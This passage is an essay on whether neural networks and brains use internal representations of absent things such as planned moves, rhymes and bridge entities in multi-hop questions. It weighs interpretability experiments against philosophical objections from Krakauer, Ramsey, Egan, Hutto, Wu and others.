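Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question, so researchers turn this off to measure what the models can do without it. Detkov and colleagues did so for 15 models with publicly available weights, and tested each model only on questions for which it could recall every fact in the chain. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered between 37 and 64 per cent of two-hop questions, but at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops.

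These models did much better when the prompt stated the facts, which used invented names and were mixed with sixteen irrelevant chains. All of them got 100 per cent of the two-hop questions right. Kimi still got 99 per cent right at three hops, but this fell to 58 per cent at five and 29 per cent at six. Attention heads can look up a fact in the prompt at any layer, but a fact in the weights is available only where training happened to store it.

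Even looking up two stated facts seems to require a large model. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of them shared a birth year with each of three others, and asked when one of the others was born. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about half of these questions correctly, compared with a third by guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

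Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that leading companies' models could solve without written reasoning (chain of thought, or "CoT") doubled about once a year from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37 such tests, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, and did much better on tasks that need several steps in a row, including looking up chains of facts. So small networks' failures are not evidence of a fixed limit on transformers. The scores don't show whether Astra represents each middle item or stores a very large number of direct links. Finding out would take experiments like the ones on Haiku and Sonnet.

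### Writing the middle step down

A model that reasons in writing might answer, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The first step needs only a cached link from "Dallas" to "Texas". By the time the model names the capital, "Texas" is part of its input, so a cached link from "capital of Texas" to "Austin" is enough for the second step. The text serves as an external memory, so the network doesn't need an internal stand-in for an absent state.

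The results from Karmim and colleagues give an idea of how much writing down the middle step can help. If their model wrote down the friend's name and then answered a separate question about that friend, with 97 per cent accuracy at each step, it would get both right about 94 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.97). Without the written name, it succeeded about 1 per cent of the time.

Writing out the middle step also solves the problem of reaching the bridge entity too late. The model runs through all its layers again for each new token, so an entity it identified only in the last layer is available to the first layer on the next run. The shared weights in Zhang and colleagues' network have a similar effect without any text.

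The ablation experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* fits this account. Removing the strongest patterns from Sonnet 4.5 damaged its answers to school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

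However, a model has to produce the middle item before it can read it back. In the Dallas question, the words "the state containing" specify what to look up. But if a user asks whether someone in Dallas could drive to the governor's office by noon, the question doesn't mention a state or a capital. Something in the model's activations has to lead it to write "Texas" or "Austin", much as something in Benedetta had to select the sign for the trains.

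The model may also not use the step it writes, since the direct link from Dallas to Austin is still there. An experimenter can test this without touching the activations, by changing "Texas" to "California" in the model's written reasoning. If the model then writes "Sacramento", it is relying on the text, and if it still writes "Austin", it is getting the answer some other way.

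## Can the findings be explained without representation?

Networks don't all solve a problem in the same way, even when they write the same kind of couplet. The table compares the main cases.

| System and task | What is absent | What experimenters found inside | What guided the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Later pushes | Routes for boxes and keeper | The routes, together with the visible board |
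| Leela | Third move of a line | Information about the move at its landing square | The later move, though other preferences sometimes outweighed it |
| MuZero | Positions after imagined moves | Hidden states designed for the purpose | The hidden states, along with the learned policy |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Last word of the line | Features for particular words, in about half of the poems | The planned word, at least in some poems |
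| Claude models, two-hop questions | Bridge entity | Patterns for Texas or a spider | The bridge entity, in 54 to 70 per cent of trials |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, couplets | The coming rhyme | The rhyme, readable at the line break but idle there | The end of the first line |
| Gemma-2-2B, couplets | Last word of the line | No feature that met the standard for planning | Probably improvisation |
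| Lin and colleagues' simple network | Bridge entity | A score for the bridge entity, also idle | A direct link from subject to answer |
| Memoryless maze robot | Markers it has passed | No record of them | Its position in the corridor |

Researchers often chose puzzles and prompts where they expected to find look-ahead or a middle step, so these cases are not a fair sample of what networks do. But they do show that the fact that a problem is representation-hungry doesn't determine how a network will solve it. Several of the shortcuts relied on something outside the network that still carried the information, such as the first line of a couplet or the robot's place in a corridor.

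An opponent of representation can accept the shortcuts and the idle states. The Sokoban routes, planned rhymes and bridge entities are harder to explain without representation, because changing an inner state in those cases changed the output as if the absent route, rhyme or entity had been different.

### Causal mediators

One reply is to accept every measurement but call the inner states "causal mediators" instead of "representations". A causal mediator is an inner state that passes an effect along, whether or not it represents anything. The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey use this idea in a special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, summarises their argument that causal mediators can explain and predict just as much as representations, so scientists should demand stronger evidence before they claim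 to have found a representation.

One of their targets is *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), by Pohl, Walker and colleagues. Its main example is a person who looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it. Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that a response in the person's brain represents how ripe the apple is:

- Sensitivity: the response carries information about ripeness.
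- Specificity: most changes in the response occur only when ripeness changes.
- Invariance: the response doesn't depend on other features, such as the colour of the packaging.
- Functionality: later processes use the response, for example in the decision to eat.

With s for the ripeness and r for the response, sensitivity has an exact definition:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Sensitivity is Harding's measure of information divided by the initial uncertainty. If a response removes 1.5 of 2 bits of uncertainty, its sensitivity is 0.75. The result can mislead if the experiment leaves out a relevant feature. For example, if all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness.

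A doorbell shows why someone might want a higher standard for representation. The current in the wire carries information about whether anyone is pressing the button, changes only when someone presses or releases it, doesn't depend on who the visitor is, and makes the bell ring. An electrician with a battery can even cause a false alarm. Yet we can explain all this without mentioning representation, by saying that the button closes a circuit and the current moves the hammer.

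Many network researchers already describe their work in similar terms. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller et al. (2024) treat the study of a language model's internal mechanisms as a search for causal graphs that show how intermediate computations mediate its outputs. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle distinguish a mere encoding from a "Representation", and use causal perturbation to measure Representation. This test excludes the rhyme information that Llama doesn't use at the line break, but the current in a doorbell would probably still count as a Representation.

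### What the word predicts

The claim that representation adds no predictive power seems too strong for some of the experiments. Suppose that replacing one pattern in a model's activations changes its answer about a capital from "Paris" to "Beijing". If we know only that the pattern mediates this answer, we have no reason to expect the replacement to change answers about the country's language or continent. If the pattern represents France, it should change those answers too. Anthropic's researchers found that it did. The prediction could have been wrong, since similar swaps often failed with numbers.

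Krakauer and Ramsey could refine their description to say that the pattern mediates every answer that depends on the country. This would make the same predictions, but only by grouping the effects by country, which is what a representationalist means by the pattern's content. Geiger and colleagues also think questions about representation are best explored together with questions about generalisation and prediction.

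A further dispute is whether content is part of the explanation or only a way of presenting it. The philosopher Frances Egan calls content a "gloss", which helps people understand a mechanism but is not part of the theory of how it works. Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies object that neuroscientists cannot identify the vehicles, the physical states that carry content, without first assigning contents to them. In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that a researcher has to look for something, such as a feature of the stimulus or an aspect of behaviour. The same holds for networks, since Bush and colleagues found the Sokoban routes by training probes on where boxes would later go. But once they had found the activations, they could in principle have calculated the rest of the network's computation from the weights without mentioning boxes.

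*Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* argues against Egan that content can sometimes be part of the causal explanation. In *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a more practical reason for talking about content, which is that it lets neuroscientists link a brain response to an object in the world while ignoring the causal steps between them. Content is useful for describing networks in the same way, because an explanation that mentions "Texas" is easier to follow than one that lists thousands of activations. Further swaps are unlikely to show whether Egan is right, since both sides expect the same results.

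### Consuming a representation

Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey would base a higher standard partly on how a state "gets 'consumed' in higher-level computational operations". A more exact test would be whether later processes can use the state in several ways, depending on what it stands for and what else they are processing. The doorbell's current fails this test because it can only ring the bell.

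Rewriting a plan would not pass the test if it changed only the next move. But in the Sokoban network, other operations extend, weaken or suppress a path once it exists, and the network completed a whole route after researchers wrote in the first step. These operations consume the path in a fairly demanding sense, although each is simple and it is unclear whether Krakauer and Ramsey would call any of them "higher-level".

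A sceptic could still say that a planned push is only a command. Zina Ward, in the same special issue, asks what makes a command a representation rather than a trigger. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, she answers that a directive representation brings about its outcome in a way that is not tied to any one behaviour. A planned push to the right seems to meet this condition, because the keeper must first get to the left side of the box, and the steps this takes depend on where the keeper is and which squares are free.

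The contrast is clearer in the couplet experiments. The feature for "around" acted as a trigger when Jacopin injected it into Gemma-2-2B, whereas Haiku led up to "green" with several other words that depended on the poem.

Guest and Martin raise a related worry in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, whose title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake cannot list a small cake as an ingredient. They argue that a theory that explains navigation by a map in the brain has the same fault if it doesn't explain what reads the map or how the map gets its meaning. The scientist then supplies the interpretation, and the ability remains unexplained. This is a fair warning about probes, whose labels come from researchers. It applies less to the Sokoban paths, because Taufeeque and colleagues traced in the weights how the network reads and changes them,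 and no part of that process has to understand a map.

Krakauer also argued for a stricter requirement in a review of a book by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On this view, a system has representations only if it works with some kind of decoupled model, one that can run without input from the thing it models. MuZero meets this requirement best, since Leela and the Sokoban network receive the real board throughout. But MuZero's hidden states may also reveal the least about the board, so its model may not be the most detailed of the three.

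### Anticipation without a model

Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey argued in 2010 that a system can anticipate events without an internal model. *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* describes the distinction they use. In weak anticipation, a system predicts events from a model of its environment. In strong anticipation, lawful regularities between the system and its environment let it act ahead of events without predicting them. *Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* cites lasers and electronic circuits as evidence that strong anticipation is possible, since they can anticipate but cannot make inferences.

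Two coupled devices show how this can work. The leader's state x changes according to a fixed law, and the follower's state y changes according to the same law with a correction:

dx/dt = f(x(t))

dy/dt = f(y(t)) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

The correction compares the leader's state now with the follower's state a short time τ ago, and k sets its strength. Suppose the follower is ahead by exactly τ, so that y(t) = x(t + τ). Then y(t − τ) equals x(t), so the correction is zero and the follower stays ahead. If τ is half a second, the follower reaches every peak half a second before the leader. With a suitable k and a short enough τ, the follower can settle into this lead by itself. If τ is too long, the corrections come too late and the follower may overshoot.

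The follower never computes a list of the leader's future states. A representationalist could object that f, the leader's own law, is built into the follower and is a model of the leader. Even without that objection, the example depends on a continuing signal from the leader. Leela receives a single board, which does not change while the network computes, so there is no changing signal for it to follow.

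Strong anticipation is also hard to use to explain how a system handles futures that never happen. The follower has a state that matches what the leader will do, but no state for what the leader might have done instead. By contrast, Leela often processed winning lines that it later rejected, and MuZero's search computes states for moves it never plays.

The theory is about how systems keep ahead of events, so it can't explain how a model finds a bridge entity such as Texas, which comes from an unstated fact that was already true. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, which defends representational mechanisms, makes a related distinction. It reserves "anticipation" for predictions about the future, since the brain may also predict what is happening now.

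The dynamical account does better with some of the other cases. The Qwen-3 models' couplets fit it fairly well, since a word already in the text helped to guide the rhyme. The Sokoban network is a dynamical system too, since it repeatedly applies the same calculation to its activations. But an equation for those activations would not by itself explain why making them positive next to a wall produced a plan that went through the wall. To explain that, we have to say that the activations normally mark the route as blocked.

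### Intelligence without content

Others argue that intelligence never required representation. *Rethinking intelligence*, a conference paper from the University of Luxembourg, criticises an argument about language models that runs as follows:

1. Intelligence requires mental representations with meaning, and the system has to use them to produce behaviour.
2. Studying only a language model's inputs and outputs cannot show that it meets this requirement.
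3. Such studies therefore give no reason to think that language models are intelligent.

The paper rejects the first premise. It points out that many definitions of intelligence in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence do not mention representation. It also argues that mental contents do not cause behaviour even in people, so a definition of intelligence that required them to do so would exclude humans. It proposes assessing intelligence by things that are easier to measure, such as successful behaviour, the complexity of the mechanism and the conditions under which the system learned.

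This is a good reason to leave representation out of the definition of intelligence, but it doesn't explain how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin. The paper allows that representation may be an important concept for explaining the behaviour of AI systems, as long as nobody assumes that contents have causal powers. It therefore objects only to a strong reading of the experiments. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein also separate having representations from having a mind. They think that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models also have the robust dispositions to act that a mind would require.

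On a more mechanistic version of the objection, training fits a network to so many examples that it can handle new cases by their similarity to old ones. This is the cached-response account again, and it explains a good deal. But it describes how a network acquired an ability, while the experiments examine the operations that training produced. In the Sokoban network, which was fitted to its levels in this way, these included operations that build and revise routes.

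### Content from a history of selection

Even if an activation stands in for Texas, its content might depend on human interpreters, as a printed map's does. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that it need not. In their view, a state can represent something in the world if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected it because carrying that information helped the system.

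A language model can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote its training text. We also learn about ancient cities indirectly. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards things like factual accuracy. If training keeps a state because it leads to true answers, the state has been useful because of how the world is. They argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. For instance, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board because tracking it helps the model predict the next move.

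The same reasoning applies to the Sokoban network. Training presumably kept the path channels because tracking later pushes helped the network finish levels. This reasoning does not imply that the network has a mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without understanding language or being conscious.

A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, replied to their online summary with the example of a PID controller, a common device that keeps a temperature or speed close to a set value. Engineers also tune its internal states to guide successful behaviour, so Kryszak asked what the difference was. If a useful signal and a history of selection are enough for content, very simple machines such as PID controllers and Watt's governor may have it.

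In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a 2021 reply to his reviewers, Shea accepts that a simple system may contain representations even if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning them. He tells Krakauer that scientists discover representations rather than posit them when nothing else will explain the behaviour. Similarly, we need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not the path of a cannonball, yet the structures the theory describes exist on Earth too. The test for representation is whether the system performs its task by computing over internal states that bear useful relations to the world.

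Not every successful system does this. Krakauer's example was a frog that can still wipe an irritant off various parts of its skin after its brain has been destroyed. Shea replies that the frog may have only a collection of direct links from touch to movement, in which case it succeeds without representations. Whether the frog works this way is an empirical question.

This defence of representation partly undermines Clark and Toribio's position, because they granted that simple robots work without it. If Shea is right, some of those robots may have had representations too. An absent target would then make representations easier to detect and more useful in explanations, but it would not be what makes a state a representation.

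Hutto and Myin would reject all of this. They think a history of selection explains why a system responds to something, but not how its states come to be true or false. Replacing Texas with California can't refute them, because they could accept that Haiku then answered "Sacramento" and still deny that anything inside it was false.

### Whether the attribution begs the question

The philosopher Yiling Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system comes to represent anything. Wu argues that the main theories of mind, from those that posit mental symbols to enactivism, all assume at some point that the system can already represent. For example, Dretske proposed that a state starts to represent something when a learning process gives it the function of indicating that thing. Wu objects that a system can acquire such a function only if it already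 has the right organisation, and that this organisation is part of what the theory should explain.

Wu's argument concerns the origin of representation, and Wu allows that a network's activations may count as representations in a weaker sense. The argument doesn't show that researchers assume what they set out to prove when they say that a language model represents Texas. Researchers also don't need a theory of how content began to test whether a state guides the output, and the result can be negative, as it was at Llama's line break.

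Wu's own standard is hard to meet, however. The state must be directed at something, later operations must respond to what it is about, and the system itself, not just an observer, must in some way register its errors. When Haiku answered "Sacramento" to a prompt about Dallas, it gave no sign of registering the error. The Sokoban network comes closer, because a wall weakens a faulty planned path before the keeper moves.

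Wu also distinguishes responding to content from responding to a state's position in a statistical space. It is hard to see how an experiment could separate the two in a language model. The pattern for France may resemble those for other countries because the countries' names appear in similar sentences, but those sentences are similar partly because France is a country.

Wu is interested in how systems start to represent, and says that every cognitive system studied before language models had already done so before anyone could examine it. With a network, researchers could repeat the probes and patches on copies saved during training to find out whether the information appears before the network starts to use it. This would show how a stand-in develops, but not why it counts as one.

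### From networks to animals and people

The networks show most clearly that a physical system can solve problems about absent things by using states that stand in for them. Researchers can explain how it does so without assuming an inner reader. This answers anyone who doubts that such a mechanism could work, but it doesn't show that a brain works the same way. Guest and Martin, who criticise careless parallels between artificial networks and brains, point out that a calculator and a person can both add, though they may do it by quite different means.

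The evidence that training tends to produce stand-ins is mixed. Five Sokoban networks developed the same kinds of path channels from different random starting points, but their designers had supplied part of the structure by giving each network a grid of activations that matched the board. Different language models used different mechanisms to write couplets. In the experiments with invented people, whether a model could chain facts depended on what other information about those people was in the training text.

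Language models also have the unusual advantage of learning from text by people who planned their rhymes and reasoned about absent things. A model that predicts such text well may need internal states that correspond to those plans. Its success is weak evidence about whether a creature without such examples would develop stand-ins. The Sokoban network is better evidence because it learned from rewards alone.

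Researchers need evidence from minds to show that minds use stand-ins, and some of that evidence counts against the claim. Clark and Grush's emulator theory explains how people control their movements, but Shea describes experiments published in 2021 by Krakauer and two colleagues that support a rival account of how people adapt their movements to errors. On that account, people adjust the link from goal to movement directly, without first correcting a model of the arm.

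Navigation is a better case for internal models. Cells in a rat's hippocampus respond to particular places, and they sometimes fire in sequence when the rat is resting or about to choose a path, as if the rat were running through a route. Krakauer objected that there was little evidence that these sequences guide the rat's choice. In 2021, Shea cited a study of people that suggested such sequences do guide choice, but agreed that the evidence was not yet conclusive.

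Shea also mentions an alternative that lies between a cached response and a full model. A successor representation stores how often the animal can expect to visit each place from where it is now, with later visits counting for less. The value of a place s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to place s′, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum covers all places. If a rat learns that food has moved from one familiar place to another, it only has to change R and can choose well at once. If the rat sees someone block a corridor, M is out of date, because M reflects where the rat's usual movements led before the corridor was blocked. The rat would have to explore again, or mentally rehearse the new layout, before it could rely on M.

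Shea counts the stored values as representations too, since the animal computes with them to perform a task. But they would not let the rat work out the effect of the blocked corridor step by step, so moving a wall is a better test for an internal model than moving the food. To find out whether the firing sequences guide the choice, experimenters would have to change a sequence and see whether the rat takes the new route, as researchers did with the planned routes in the Sokoban network.
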